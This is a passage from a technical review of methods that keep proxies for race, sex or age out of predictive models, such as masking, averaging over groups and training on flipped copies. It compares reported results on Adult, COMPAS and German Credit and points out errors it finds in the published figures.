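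In the numerical example, training with race keeps the weight on X at 1. Masking then removes the direct bonus, leaving a group difference of 2.

The method aims to meet two requirements. First, the model must give the same score to people who differ only in the protected attribute. Second, it must not reverse the full model's ranking of two people from the same group, and it must score them equally if the full model does. The second requirement rests on the idea that race cannot explain a difference between two people of the same race, so the full model's ranking within a group should reflect their other qualities. The unaware interest-rate model violates this requirement because it gives different rates to two white applicants with the same salary if they live in different neighbourhoods, while a model that knows their race gives them the same rate.

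However, the ranking test can miss proxying. In the example with only X and A, the unaware prediction 0.5 + 1.5X ranks people within each group exactly as the full model does. It passes both parts of the standard, even though it leaves a group difference of 3 instead of 2.

Ghili and colleagues prove that train then mask gives the most accurate model that meets their standard, provided that the full model is separable. This means that its score has the form

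h(race, other features) = g(race, K(other features))

where K summarises the other features in one number and g always rises with K, or always falls. In practice, the model must be able to rank two people of the same race without knowing which race it is. A logistic regression without interactions between features qualifies. A model that rewards white applicants for a long stay at one address and penalises Black applicants for it does not, because treating everyone as white would give a different ranking from treating everyone as Black.

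They tested the method on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, where the protected attributes are sex, age and race, respectively. The comparison did not include shuffling or copying, but the models trained without the protected attribute show what the theory predicts for both. The table gives averages over ten runs with linear support vector machines, which, like logistic regression, add up weighted features.

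| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Favourable rate, protected group | Favourable rate, other group | Group gap | Same-group pairs reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, full model | 0.825 | 0.078 | 0.248 | 0.170 | – |
| Adult, attribute deleted | 0.824 | 0.080 | 0.243 | 0.163 | 1.6% |
| Adult, train then mask | 0.823 | 0.096 | 0.188 | 0.092 | 0% |
| German Credit, full model | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.26 | – |
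| German Credit, attribute deleted | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 1.6% |
| German Credit, train then mask | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0% |
| COMPAS, full model | 0.768 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.35 | – |
| COMPAS, attribute deleted | 0.765 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.5% |
| COMPAS, train then mask | 0.766 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0% |

On Adult, deleting sex barely changes the group gap, so shuffling it or adding copies with sex flipped should barely help either. On COMPAS, deleting race removes more than a third of the gap, and masking removes little more. The benefit of masking varies a lot between datasets.

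The fall from 0.163 to 0.092 on Adult is also less impressive than it looks. Compared with deletion, masking raised the favourable rate for women by 1.6 percentage points and lowered it for men by 5.5, so most of the improvement came from predicting a high income for fewer men. Some of it may therefore be due to a stricter cut-off rather than better weights on the other features.

Neural networks are generally not separable, so the guarantee does not apply to them. In Ghili and colleagues' tests on Adult, masking still cut the gap to 0.101, compared with 0.167 for a network trained without sex, but it reordered 5.8% of same-group pairs. The method also extends to several protected attributes at once. On Adult, a support vector machine that treated everyone as a Black woman had a gap of 0.083 between men and women. Deleting both race and sex left a gap of 0.170.

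### Averaging over race

Economists had worked on the same problem earlier. In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) propose a method that eliminates the proxy effects of disputed features, such as zip codes and credit scores, and predicts better than a model that excludes them. Their data come from the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, which US states use to direct help to unemployed people who are likely to run out of benefits.

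Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, apply similar reasoning to decisions about whom to detain before trial. They argue that excluding every feature correlated with race is unworkable because nearly all features are. They include race when estimating the model but leave out each defendant's race when making the decision, as Chicago Policy Review's *The Dubious Nature of “Race Blind” Predictive Algorithms in the Courtroom* explains. On data from New York City, both versions of their approach substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained, compared with commonly used algorithms. Yang and Dobbie argue that their algorithms respect the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection better than algorithms that exclude race and let proxies replace it, even though using race at any stage may look legally risky.

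Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra train a full model f and average its predictions over race, using each group's share of the population:

prediction = P(white) × f(X, white) + P(Black) × f(X, Black)

This formula differs from the one for the unaware model only in its weights, which are now P(white) and P(Black), the same for everyone, instead of P(white | X) and P(Black | X), which depend on the proxies. In the postcode example, northerners and southerners both get 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, everyone gets a loan, so the group gap is zero.

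For a linear model, averaging and masking produce scores that differ only by a constant. The scores can differ more when a feature has opposite effects in the two groups. Suppose an extra year at one address adds 1 to a white applicant's score and subtracts 1 from a Black applicant's. Masking gives that year a weight of either +1 or −1, depending on which race the lender assigns to everyone. Averaging gives it a weight of 0 if the groups are the same size. This avoids the arbitrary choice of a race, but the result may describe neither group well.

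A follow-up paper, *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu, 2023), chooses the weights in the average to fit the training data as closely as possible. It proves that this method recovers the non-discriminatory rule, up to a constant, if discrimination added a fixed amount to every decision about a group and the model can represent the true rule and has enough data. The proof does not cover more complicated discrimination, such as a lender's bias against only those Black applicants who have low salaries.

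The paper tests the method on artificial data where the fair decisions are known. As the correlation between a feature and the protected attribute increased, a model trained without the attribute predicted the fair decisions less well, while the averaged model stayed accurate. A test on celebrity photographs gave a similar result. The researchers trained networks to recognise blond hair after relabelling half of the blond men in the training data as not blond. A network with no explicit information about gender still learned the false pattern, using features such as face shape as proxies. Averaging over gender brought the errors close to those of a network trained on correct labels.

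On COMPAS and German Credit, however, averaging performed about as well as deleting the protected attributes. The fair decisions are unknown for those datasets, so the comparison relied on accuracy and group disparities. The evidence that averaging beats deletion is therefore strongest on datasets where researchers added the discrimination themselves and knew its form.

### Gaps that run through other features

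Train then mask still leaves a group difference of 2 in the numerical example, because it keeps the full effect of X. If X is itself a product of discrimination, the method passes that discrimination on. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra give the example of a salary that depends on both skill and race because employers underpaid some workers. A lender could hold race constant in its model and still charge those workers more for having low salaries. Yang and Dobbie raise a similar concern about criminal records, which reflect racial bias in policing as well as past behaviour.

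One answer is to correct the feature first. In the salary case, the lender would model salary from skill and race, remove the effect of race, and use the corrected salary to set the interest rate, so that only skill would affect the rate. But this requires a good measure of skill, and someone has to decide that race's effect on salary is unfair. Causal copies, which change the features tied to race along with race itself, involve similar judgements.

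Part of the remaining gap may also be legitimate. Grabowicz and colleagues cite graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. Women had a lower overall admission rate than men, but they had applied to departments that admitted fewer people, and the process was judged legal. A model that equalised the overall rates by ignoring the choice of department would treat applicants to the same department differently. *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* also cites Ricci v. DeStefano, in which the US Supreme Court accepted a promotion exam as a business necessity despite its association with race.

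*Impartial Predictive Modeling* describes the research literature as at an impasse over which differences are explainable and which are discrimination. No one can decide this from the data alone, because a difference of 2 in X looks the same in a table whether it comes from free choices, unequal schools or underpayment.

### Correlated features and copied test data

Maughan and colleagues trained neural networks on Adult and COMPAS with a flipped copy of every row, but the copies left all correlated features unchanged. In Adult, for example, job category probably correlates with gender. A woman's flipped copy becomes male but keeps her job category, so a model can still learn to discriminate through it. Maughan and colleagues acknowledge that such a model may violate counterfactual fairness even after training on the copies.

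They also report that copying greatly improved group fairness metrics. This seems to contradict the warning, but the test sets contained flipped copies too. Each person in such a test set appears once in each group with the same other features, so any model that ignores race has a group gap of exactly zero, however much it relies on proxies. The postcode rule from the first section had a gap of 0.6 on the ten real applicants. If each of them also had a flipped copy, the rule would approve five of ten white applicants and five of ten Black applicants, a gap of zero.

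Maughan and colleagues say that the original test sets gave essentially the same results, but they publish side-by-side figures for accuracy and the detection of unfair predictions, not for group gaps. Their improvement in group metrics is therefore poor evidence that copying reduces disparities between real groups.

Their main proposal, prediction sensitivity, does take proxies into account. It uses a second model that predicts protected status from a person's features. For each feature, it multiplies two quantities: how strongly a small change in the feature would affect the second model's output, and how strongly it would affect the classifier's prediction. The sum over all features is

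prediction sensitivity = Σ |∂(predicted protected status)/∂xⱼ| × |∂(classifier's prediction)/∂xⱼ|

A high value means the classifier depends heavily on features that reveal protected status. It can be a false alarm, since a feature may be correlated with race without being affected by it.

The researchers tested whether the measure could identify people whose predictions differed between an ordinary model and one trained with flipped copies. With race as the protected attribute, its AUC on the original test sets was 0.67 for Adult and 0.75 for COMPAS, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But the copy-trained model is an unreliable reference. If both models treat someone unfairly because of her job category, their predictions agree, and the test counts her as fairly treated. Maughan and colleagues suggest that such errors may partly explain the modest performance.

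## A direct comparison of shuffling and copying on COMPAS and Adult

Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues compared shuffling with selective copying on the same data, and copying produced a smaller disparity in every trial. They concluded that models trained with copies "rely much less on proxy variables for race", which would be a real improvement if shuffling leaves proxies in place. But weaker reliance on proxies may not be the reason for the smaller disparity.

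### Four training methods and two small networks

Each trial compared four ways of training a neural network: on unmodified data, on shuffled data, with the loop that deletes rows whose prediction changes with race, and with selective copying. Each combination of dataset and network size had four trials, for 16 in all. The small network has three hidden layers and the medium one has four, with eight neurons in each hidden layer.

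These networks are tiny because the method for measuring fairness slows down quickly as networks and datasets grow. It divides each continuous feature into bins, and 11 features with ten bins each would give 100 billion cells. The study therefore also uses few features. COMPAS has two categorical and two continuous features, and Adult has five categorical and three continuous. The COMPAS table has 2,363 rows, of which 15%, or about 354 people, form the test set.

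The networks in this study predict whether the COMPAS tool's own risk score, which runs from 1 to 10, is above or below 5, not whether a defendant is re-arrested. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. An AUC of 0.81 therefore means that a network imitates the tool fairly well. It is little evidence that the network can predict crime, since the tool's three risk categories ranked pairs of defendants correctly only 63.6% of the time when ProPublica compared them with later offences.

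ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reports that the tool's scores come from 137 questions, and that race is not one of them. The networks receive only a few facts about each defendant, so race probably stands in for missing answers, such as whether the defendant has a job. ProPublica's regression fits this reading. Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, even with age, sex, previous offences, the current charge and later reoffending held constant. So if a network trained on this label treats people differently by race, that is not evidence that the tool takes race as an input.

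### Measuring fairness by formal verification

Most studies measure fairness by running a model on test cases. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues instead use formal verification, which analyses a program mathematically to establish what it does for every possible input. Their networks use a simple type of neuron that makes this feasible. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into flat-sided regions, and everyone in a region gets the same label. The calculation has four steps:

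1. Set the race input to white and find every region that gets a chosen label. Together these form the white acceptance region, A_w.
2. Do the same with race set to Black to get A_b.
3. Estimate from the data how common each combination of the other features is among white people (P_w) and among Black people (P_b).
4. Add up the probabilities over the regions.

The first two steps are exact. The third is an ordinary statistical estimate, so the final numbers are only as good as that estimate.

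The weighted symmetric difference, or WSD, measures how much treatment depends on race itself:

WSD = P_w(in A_w but not in A_b) + P_b(in A_b but not in A_w)

This is the share of white people who would lose the chosen label if their race changed, plus the same share for Black people. (The published formulas for the two halves each use the wrong group's distribution in one term, but the errors cancel in the sum.)

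WSD resembles the flip rate but leaves out people who would gain from a change of race. Under the adjusted rule from the first section, which adds 0.3 to Black applicants' scores, applicants 7, 8 and 9 would lose their loans if they were white, so WSD is 3/5, or 0.6. The flip rate also counts applicant 5, who would gain a loan, but divides by all ten people, so it is 0.4. WSD also depends on the chosen label, and falls to 0.2 if that label is a refusal.

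A second measure, the volumetric symmetric difference (VSD), uses the size of the regions and ignores how many people are in them. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues offer it as a substitute when the distribution of the features is unknown. The method with the lowest WSD also had the lowest VSD in 11 of the 16 trials, seven of eight on COMPAS but only four of eight on Adult. For small networks trained on unmodified Adult data, VSD averaged 0.293 and WSD only 0.039, presumably because race mattered mostly for combinations of features that few real people have.

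### Two versions of net preference

The claim about proxies is based on net preference (NP), which Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues describe as the difference between the groups' acceptance rates when the same acceptance region applies to both. NP is the larger of the differences calculated with A_w and A_b. Since both groups are subject to the same region, any difference must come from their other features.

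The printed formula does something else. It applies each group's own region to that group:

printed NP = |P_w(A_w) − P_b(A_b)|

This is the ordinary group gap, which mixes the direct effect of race with the effect of proxies. The adjusted rule has no group gap, so its printed NP is 0. The version in words gives 0.6, because the rule for white applicants would approve four of five white applicants and one of five Black applicants. In a shorter 2023 workshop paper, Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues write that NP "solely captures disparities arising from class-agnostic rules", which is true only of the version in words.

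The published numbers suggest that the study used the printed version of NP rather than the version in words. In seven of the eight COMPAS trials on unmodified data, NP exceeds WSD by between 0.225 and 0.234, although WSD ranges from 0.115 to 0.202. If race and the proxies push decisions in the same direction, the group gap is the sum of WSD and a part due to other features, so it should exceed WSD by a nearly constant amount. There is no obvious reason for the version in words to rise one-for-one with WSD. NP in this study is therefore best read as a group gap, though this is an inference from the pattern.

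### Results

The table gives averages over four trials with the small network. The last column shows the NP averages as published.

| Dataset and method | AUC | WSD | NP, recalculated | NP, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, unmodified | 0.811 | 0.155 | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| COMPAS, shuffling | 0.805 | 0.029 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| COMPAS, deletion | 0.808 | 0.099 | 0.295 | 0.099 |
| COMPAS, selective copying | 0.807 | 0.023 | 0.089 | 0.023 |
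| Adult, unmodified | 0.836 | 0.039 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| Adult, shuffling | 0.834 | 0.023 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Adult, deletion | 0.835 | 0.026 | 0.099 | 0.026 |
| Adult, selective copying | 0.832 | 0.009 | 0.030 | 0.009 |

The published NP averages for deletion and copying are wrong. They repeat the WSD averages for both datasets and both network sizes, so the recalculated column uses the results of the individual trials. The mistake makes both methods look better than they were. On COMPAS, it makes deletion look better than shuffling, although deletion was clearly worse.

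On COMPAS, shuffling and copying reduced the direct use of race by about the same amount, almost to zero. Shuffling also reduced NP by 43%, which makes sense if NP includes the direct effect of race. Copying reduced NP by 77%. On Adult, shuffling lowered NP only slightly, while copying lowered it by 79%. None of the methods reduced average AUC by as much as 0.01.

The medium networks gave similar NP results. On COMPAS, NP averaged 0.396 with unmodified data, 0.210 with shuffling and 0.098 with copying. On Adult, the averages were 0.154, 0.109 and 0.019. Copying did less well on WSD. With medium networks on COMPAS, WSD averaged 0.049 after copying and 0.018 after shuffling.

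The result for copying in the first medium-network trial on Adult looks like a transcription error. Its AUC and WSD match those for unmodified data to four decimal places, while its NP matches the one for copying in the first small-network trial. Leaving this result out barely changes the average NP for copying.

Shuffling raised NP in two of the eight Adult trials, from 0.103 to 0.132 with a small network and from 0.062 to 0.115 with a medium one. Random variation in training is a more likely cause than omitted-variable bias, which would predict that proxies gain weight when race stops being informative. Proxies cannot explain why WSD also rose in the small-network trial, from 0.019 to 0.029.

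Such variation can be large. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained the same network 50 times on a census income task similar to Adult. Group fairness varied widely between runs, while overall performance stayed fairly stable. Most of the variation came from the order in which the network saw the training examples. Four trials are few for averaging a measure this noisy. Still, copying had a lower NP than shuffling in all 16 trials, which would be very unlikely if the methods were equally good.

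The paper's headline figure, an average reduction in unfairness of 65.4%, covers shuffling and deletion as well as copying, so it is little guide to the effect of copying alone. Averaging the percentage reductions in WSD over all three methods, both datasets and both network sizes gives 63%. The workshop paper repeats the 65.4% figure but reports results only for Adult, for which the same calculation gives 60%.

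### Why copying should only match shuffling

With two racial groups, the loop decides whether to copy a row by comparing the model's predictions f(x, white) and f(x, Black). Both depend only on the person's other features, x. So the loop copies either everyone with those features or nobody with them, whatever their race or label. If w(x) is the number of versions of each such person in the final table, then

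P′(X, Y) ∝ w(X) × P(X, Y), and therefore P′(Y | X) = P(Y | X)

If each copy keeps its recorded label, copying adds rows for some combinations of features but does not change the share of positive labels within each combination.

If the model is flexible enough to learn the best predictor, every decision after copying is the same as an unaware model's and the same as after shuffling. Where the loop has copied people, race is balanced and the best score is E[Y | X], which is also the unaware model's score. Where it has not copied anyone, the model can still use race, but a person's two possible scores are on the same side of the threshold. E[Y | X] is a weighted average of those two scores, so it is on that side too.

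In the postcode example from the previous section, changing the recorded race changes everyone's decision, so the loop copies everyone and the retrained model has a group gap of 0.8, the same as after shuffling.

NP after copying should therefore have been about 0.22 on COMPAS and 0.12 on Adult, but it was 0.09 and 0.03. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues do not investigate why, so the explanations below are inferences from their results.

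### Race as a counterweight to proxies

If NP is the group gap, a network could lower it by using race to offset the proxies, as the adjusted rule does. WSD limits this effect, because if everyone faced the acceptance region of the group that the proxies favour, the gap between the groups could be at most NP + WSD. After copying, that sum averages 0.112 on COMPAS and 0.039 on Adult for the small networks. Both values are far below the gaps that remained after shuffling, so offsetting can account for only a small part of the difference between shuffling and copying.

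### Networks too small to fit the data

Copying also gives more weight to people near the threshold, which can change what a model learns if it is too simple for its data. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve has to be wrong somewhere, and extra weight on one stretch of the curve moves the errors elsewhere. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this for a family of regression methods. With enough data, the weights matter only if the model can't represent the true relationship, in which case they determine which approximation it learns. A network with eight neurons per layer might be too simple in this sense, and the approximation it learned after copying might happen to rely less on proxies.

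Large networks often behave differently. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs while giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights mattered early in training, but their effect faded. By the end, an average of 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on the label of a given test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The later experiments in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) were consistent with this. But Byrd and Lipton's networks could classify every training image correctly. No network can do that on COMPAS if people with identical features have different labels, so weights could still matter there, even for a large network.

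The advantage of copying did not shrink noticeably when the networks gained a fourth layer, though it should have if small size were the cause. The medium networks also had no better AUC than the small ones, which suggests that the small ones were already big enough for so few features. This is evidence against the small-network explanation, but one extra layer is a weak test.

### A shifted acceptance rate

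A network that gives almost everyone the same label has a small group gap, even if its scores depend heavily on proxies. AUC would not show that almost everyone gets the same label, because it depends only on how the network ranks people.

For example, suppose scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, and the group averages are 0.55 standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between the averages accepts 61% of one group and 39% of the other, a gap of 0.22. Raising the threshold by 1.34 standard deviations lowers these shares to 14% and 5%, a gap of 0.09. These figures are close to the COMPAS results for shuffling and copying, but the ranking is identical at both thresholds.

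Selective copying could cause such a shift if the researchers' code followed their ambiguous pseudocode literally and used each model's predictions as labels to train the next. A slight tendency to predict the more common label too often could then build up over as many as 20 rounds. Nothing in the paper confirms that this happened.

The steady AUC makes a shift somewhat more plausible than a real change in how the networks used proxies. The COMPAS networks had few features, and relying less on any that correlate with race would probably have reduced their predictive power. But the shift would have to be drastic. By ProPublica's counts, about half of the Black and white defendants have a medium or high score, whereas only about a tenth of people in the bell-curve example are above the higher threshold. In one COMPAS trial, copying left an NP of just 0.013. For a shift to produce a gap that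 small, even with some help from offsetting, the network would have to give about 95% of people the same label.

### Measurements that would decide between the explanations

The most useful missing numbers are the share of people each network accepts and its accuracy at the threshold. If the networks trained on copies accept about as many people as the others, a shift is not the explanation. It is well established that one measure of performance is not enough. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) tested 17 methods and found that performance fell in 42% to 66% of the scenarios, depending on which of 11 measures was used. A network that accepted everyone would also be a useful benchmark, since its WSD and NP would both be zero. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* found only four publications that included such a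 constant classifier.

Researchers could also set each network's threshold so that all of them accept the same share of people, and then compare the group gaps. If copying no longer had an advantage, its earlier advantage came from the acceptance rate. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, propose a measure that does not depend on a single threshold. It is the area between the two groups' cumulative score curves, which equals the average absolute group gap over all thresholds from 0 to 1. But it would not settle this question, because it also shrinks if all of a network's scores move towards 0 or 1.

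To test for proxies directly, one would calculate NP as it is described in words and report the results for A_w and A_b separately. Economists have long split group differences in this way with the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, and the answer can depend heavily on which group's rule one applies. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) used it on 139 subsets of intensive-care data to split the difference in death rates between men and women into a part due to patients' characteristics and a part due to everything else. Switching the reference group reversed the sign of at least one part in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with a large pretrained network, although most of these reversals were not statistically significant.

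Two more training methods would isolate the effect of the weights. One is an unaware model, which Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues did not include and which should perform about as well as shuffling. The other is a model trained on the final table from selective copying with the race column deleted, which keeps the same weights and labels but prevents the model from using race. If its group gap at an equal acceptance rate were as low as with copying, the extra weight on people near the threshold would be enough to explain the result, and flipping their race would have added nothing.

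## What other experiments with flipped copies found

Selective copying did better than shuffling on COMPAS and Adult, but flipping race may not have been the reason. Other researchers have used flipped rows to find training rows to delete, to train a second model, and to teach a network to treat two people as alike. Some measured the flip rate and others measured the group gap, and a method can do well on one measure without doing well on the other.

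### Flip rate: deleting influential rows

The deletion loop removes rows whose own predictions change with race. These are not necessarily the rows that taught the model to use race. Verma, Ernst and Just (2021), in *Removing biased data to improve fairness and accuracy*, look for the second kind:

1. Train a model, then invent random pairs of people who differ only in the protected attribute, 100 pairs for every row of data.
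2. Keep the pairs for which the model makes two different predictions.
3. In each pair, treat the prediction that the model is less confident about as the unfair one.
4. Rank the training rows by how much they contributed to the unfair predictions. The ranking uses influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change without a given row.
5. Delete the top 1% of rows, retrain and measure again. Continue until the share of pairs with different predictions stops falling.

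An example with seven past loan decisions illustrates this. The bank refused one Black applicant with a high income, although it lent to every white applicant in the same income range. A model trained on all seven decisions treats 26% of the random pairs differently. Removing the refused applicant from the training data lowers the share to 0.14%. Also deleting the next row in the ranking raises it to 16%, because that row holds the only Black applicant the bank approved, and without it race again predicts refusal.

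Verma and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks from six datasets, training 240 small neural networks per task with different settings and data splits. The table shows the network with the lowest flip rate for each method. Group gaps are in percentage points.

| Task | Flip rate, unmodified data | Gap, unmodified data | Gap, attribute deleted | Gap, rows deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 19% | 29 | 13 | 7.8 |
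| Adult, race | 11% | 21 | 13 | 10 |
| COMPAS, race, actual reoffending | 0.013% | 21 | 26 | 25 |
| COMPAS, race, predicted reoffending | 0.045% | 39 | 25 | 23 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 4.7% | 21 | 13 | 13 |

Deleting rows brought the flip rate to zero in all eight tasks, but deleting the protected attribute necessarily does the same. The two methods also had the same average group gap. One task uses a salary dataset of only 52 people, about ten of them in the test set. Without that task, the average gap is 13 points for deleting the attribute and 14 for deleting rows. In three tasks, deleting rows increased the gap.

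Deleting rows raised average accuracy from 81% to 87%, while deleting the attribute raised it to 85%. But Verma and colleagues measured accuracy on test sets from which they had removed every row that any of the 240 runs had deleted as biased. They reason that a model should match fair decisions rather than biased ones, but they used their own method to determine which decisions count as fair, so the test favours that method. When they picked the most accurate network instead of the one with the lowest flip rate, that network predicted reoffending in COMPAS with 100% accuracy. Nobody can predict reoffending that well, so the removed rows must have included the hard cases.

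The flip rates for COMPAS are also strangely low. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues' networks, which predicted the COMPAS tool's score, had an average WSD of 0.155 with unmodified data, hundreds of times higher than 0.045%. This is probably mainly because the two studies counted different people. Verma and colleagues draw each feature at random from its whole range, so many of their invented defendants have an extreme number of previous offences and would get the same prediction whatever their race. Real defendants are more often near the threshold, so race can still affect the predictions for many of them when the flip rate for invented defendants is close to zero.

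In a second set of tests, the paired people could also differ by up to 10% on numerical features, so deleting the protected attribute no longer guaranteed a score of zero. Deleting the attribute gave an average rate of 1.2%, compared with 0.65% for deleting rows and 5.6% for unmodified data. This is the best evidence that deleting rows has a benefit beyond that of deleting the attribute, but the advantage came from datasets other than Adult. For race on Adult, the rate was 0.67% with rows deleted and 0.0004% with the attribute deleted.

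### Flip rate: retraining on cases found by automated testing

Inventing people at random is a slow way to find predictions that depend on race. The method in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) instead starts from a real row and checks whether flipping the protected attribute changes the prediction. If it does not, the method adjusts the other features until flipping does change the prediction, guided by the network's gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes with each feature. It then searches nearby for more cases. On tabular data, this found about 25 times as many cases as earlier methods in the same time.

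Retraining on the discovered cases reduced this kind of dependence on the protected attribute by an average of 57.2% on the tabular datasets. Deleting the protected column would have reduced it by 100%, so retraining is a worse choice if a low flip rate is the only goal.

The procedure resembles selective copying, but it uses invented people, who have no recorded outcome, so someone or something has to label them. Giving both members of a pair the same label teaches the network to ignore race for people like them. But whether that label is approval or refusal also moves the threshold for those people, and the flip rate does not show in which direction.

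### Group gap: choosing rows with a flip test

*Towards Fair Machine Learning Software* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses flipped copies to choose rows but evaluates the result with group measures. For each row, its method, the Counterfactual Fair Software Approach (CFSA), trains a classifier on all the other rows and compares the classifier's scores for the person and for the person's flipped copy. The row's bias score is the difference between the two scores, plus 1 if they fall on opposite sides of 0.5. A person with scores of 0.55 and 0.45 therefore gets a bias score of 1.1. A person with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 gets 0.3, whereas selective copying would ignore that person.

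CFSA then deletes the highest-ranked rows from two sets, advantaged people with the favourable label and disadvantaged people with the unfavourable label, until both groups have the same rate of favourable labels. In the example of eight loan decisions, if the classifier reproduces the lender's rule, this removes rows 2, 3, 6 and 7, as the deletion loop does. CFSA also removes other rows that fail the flip test and replaces them with synthetic people, or with disadvantaged people whose label it changes from refusal to approval. Finally, it averages the new model's predictions with those of a model trained on the original data.

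Wang and colleagues ran CFSA 1,500 times, on ten tasks with three types of model. They judged each run with a benchmark called Fairea, which changes a random share of the original model's predictions to the most common label. Changing more predictions shrinks the group gap but lowers accuracy. A method passes if it offers a better combination of fairness and accuracy than these random changes do. CFSA passed in 85% of cases, compared with 76% for reweighing and 77% for MAAT, an earlier method.

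MAAT also deletes rows to equalise the groups' label rates and averages two models, but it picks the rows at random, so the flip test may explain some of the eight-point difference. The relabelled and synthetic rows may also explain some of it. Most of the success seems to come from equalising the label rates, which does not require flipping anyone's race.

Wang and colleagues do not report the final model's flip rate. CFSA could well leave it above zero, because half of each prediction comes from a model that was trained on the original data and can use race.

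### Group gap: flipped copies in contrastive training

*FairContrast* (Tayebi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues, 2025) tests flipped copies as a baseline for its own method. It uses contrastive learning, in which a network turns each row into a list of numbers called a representation. Training pulls the representations of chosen pairs together and pushes others apart, while a classifier learns to predict the label from the representations. The baseline adds flipped copies to this training. The protected attribute is sex on Adult and age on German Credit. Each gap is the largest from five runs.

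| Method | Adult accuracy | Adult gap | German accuracy | German gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 84.5% | 0.186 | 78.5% | 0.313 |
| Flipped copies | 84.5% | 0.164 | 78% | 0.066 |
| VIME (self-supervised) | 84.5% | 0.178 | 78% | 0.048 |
| SCARF | 82.1% | 0.185 | 73% | 0.186 |
| FairContrast (supervised) | 84.4% | 0.026 | 78% | 0.010 |

The comparison with the ordinary network does not test the effect of copying alone, because the two networks also differ in contrastive training. A fairer control would use the same contrastive training without the copies.

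Flipped copies reduced the gap by 12% on Adult and by 79% on German Credit. This may be because Adult has stronger proxies. Marital status and occupation reveal a good deal about sex, while perhaps little in German Credit reveals age. But in Ghili and colleagues' tests, deleting age from German Credit only reduced the gap from 0.26 to 0.23, so the age column does not seem to cause most of the gap.

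VIME trains a network to reconstruct hidden parts of each row. It is not designed to improve fairness, but it left an even smaller gap on German Credit than flipped copies did. Evidently, something other than flipping age can shrink the gap on this dataset.

Chance is a likely explanation. Nearly all the accuracies for German Credit are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a test set of about 200 people. The half-point loss of accuracy would then amount to one more misclassified person. Roughly 38 of the 200 would be aged 25 or under, which makes the standard error of the group gap about 0.08, and taking the largest of five runs exaggerates the gap further. The ordinary network's gap of 0.313 is also about twice the 15-point difference in the labels. Flipped copies may have helped, but the true effect is probably much smaller than 79%.

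FairContrast itself pairs each high-income man with a randomly chosen high-income woman, whose occupation, working hours and other features may also differ from his. Pulling their representations together discourages the network from using any feature that separates them, including proxies for sex. A man and his flipped copy differ only in sex, so pulling them together doesn't discourage the network from using proxies. The gaps on Adult, 0.026 for FairContrast and 0.164 with flipped copies, fit this explanation.

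FairContrast's accuracy on Adult is surprisingly high, though. Women make up a third of the dataset, so narrowing the gap by 16 points means changing the predictions for at least 5% of people. Accuracy fell by only 0.1 points, so almost half of those changes would have had to correct a mistake.

### MirrorFair: a second model trained on flipped data

Full copying puts the original and flipped rows in one table. *MirrorFair* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead trains one model on the original data and a second, the mirror model, on a copy with everyone's protected attribute flipped. Both models score each new person, and MirrorFair combines the scores.

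This small change makes a real difference in theory. In the earlier numerical example, the outcome is Y = X + 2A, where A is race. A model trained on the original data learns X + 2A. In the mirrored data, everyone with A = 1 appears as 0 and the reverse, so the mirror model learns X + 2(1 − A). The average is

½(X + 2A) + ½(X + 2(1 − A)) = X + 1

This is the same as averaging over race and leaves a group difference of 2, compared with 3 for full copying. Each of MirrorFair's two models can use race directly, so neither needs a proxy for it. For a simple model like this, the mirror model is unnecessary, since giving the original model the opposite race produces the same score.

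Xiao and colleagues' results for logistic regression on Adult follow this pattern. One woman scored 0.34 with the original model and 0.50 with the mirror model, while one man scored 0.59 and 0.42. For nearly everyone near the threshold, the mirror model's score was about 0.17 higher or lower than the original's.

MirrorFair does not always take the average, however. It has three rules, depending on how much mirroring changes the scores near the threshold:

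- If the scores barely change, disadvantaged people who score between 0.45 and 0.55 get the favourable decision.
- If the scores change by a roughly constant amount, everyone gets the average.
- If the changes are irregular, disadvantaged people near the threshold get the higher of their two scores for the favourable outcome.

Everyone else still gets the average under the first and third rules. The table shows logistic regression results averaged over 50 runs. Accuracy never fell by more than about one percentage point.

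| Task | Average change in score from mirroring | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Medical survey, race | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
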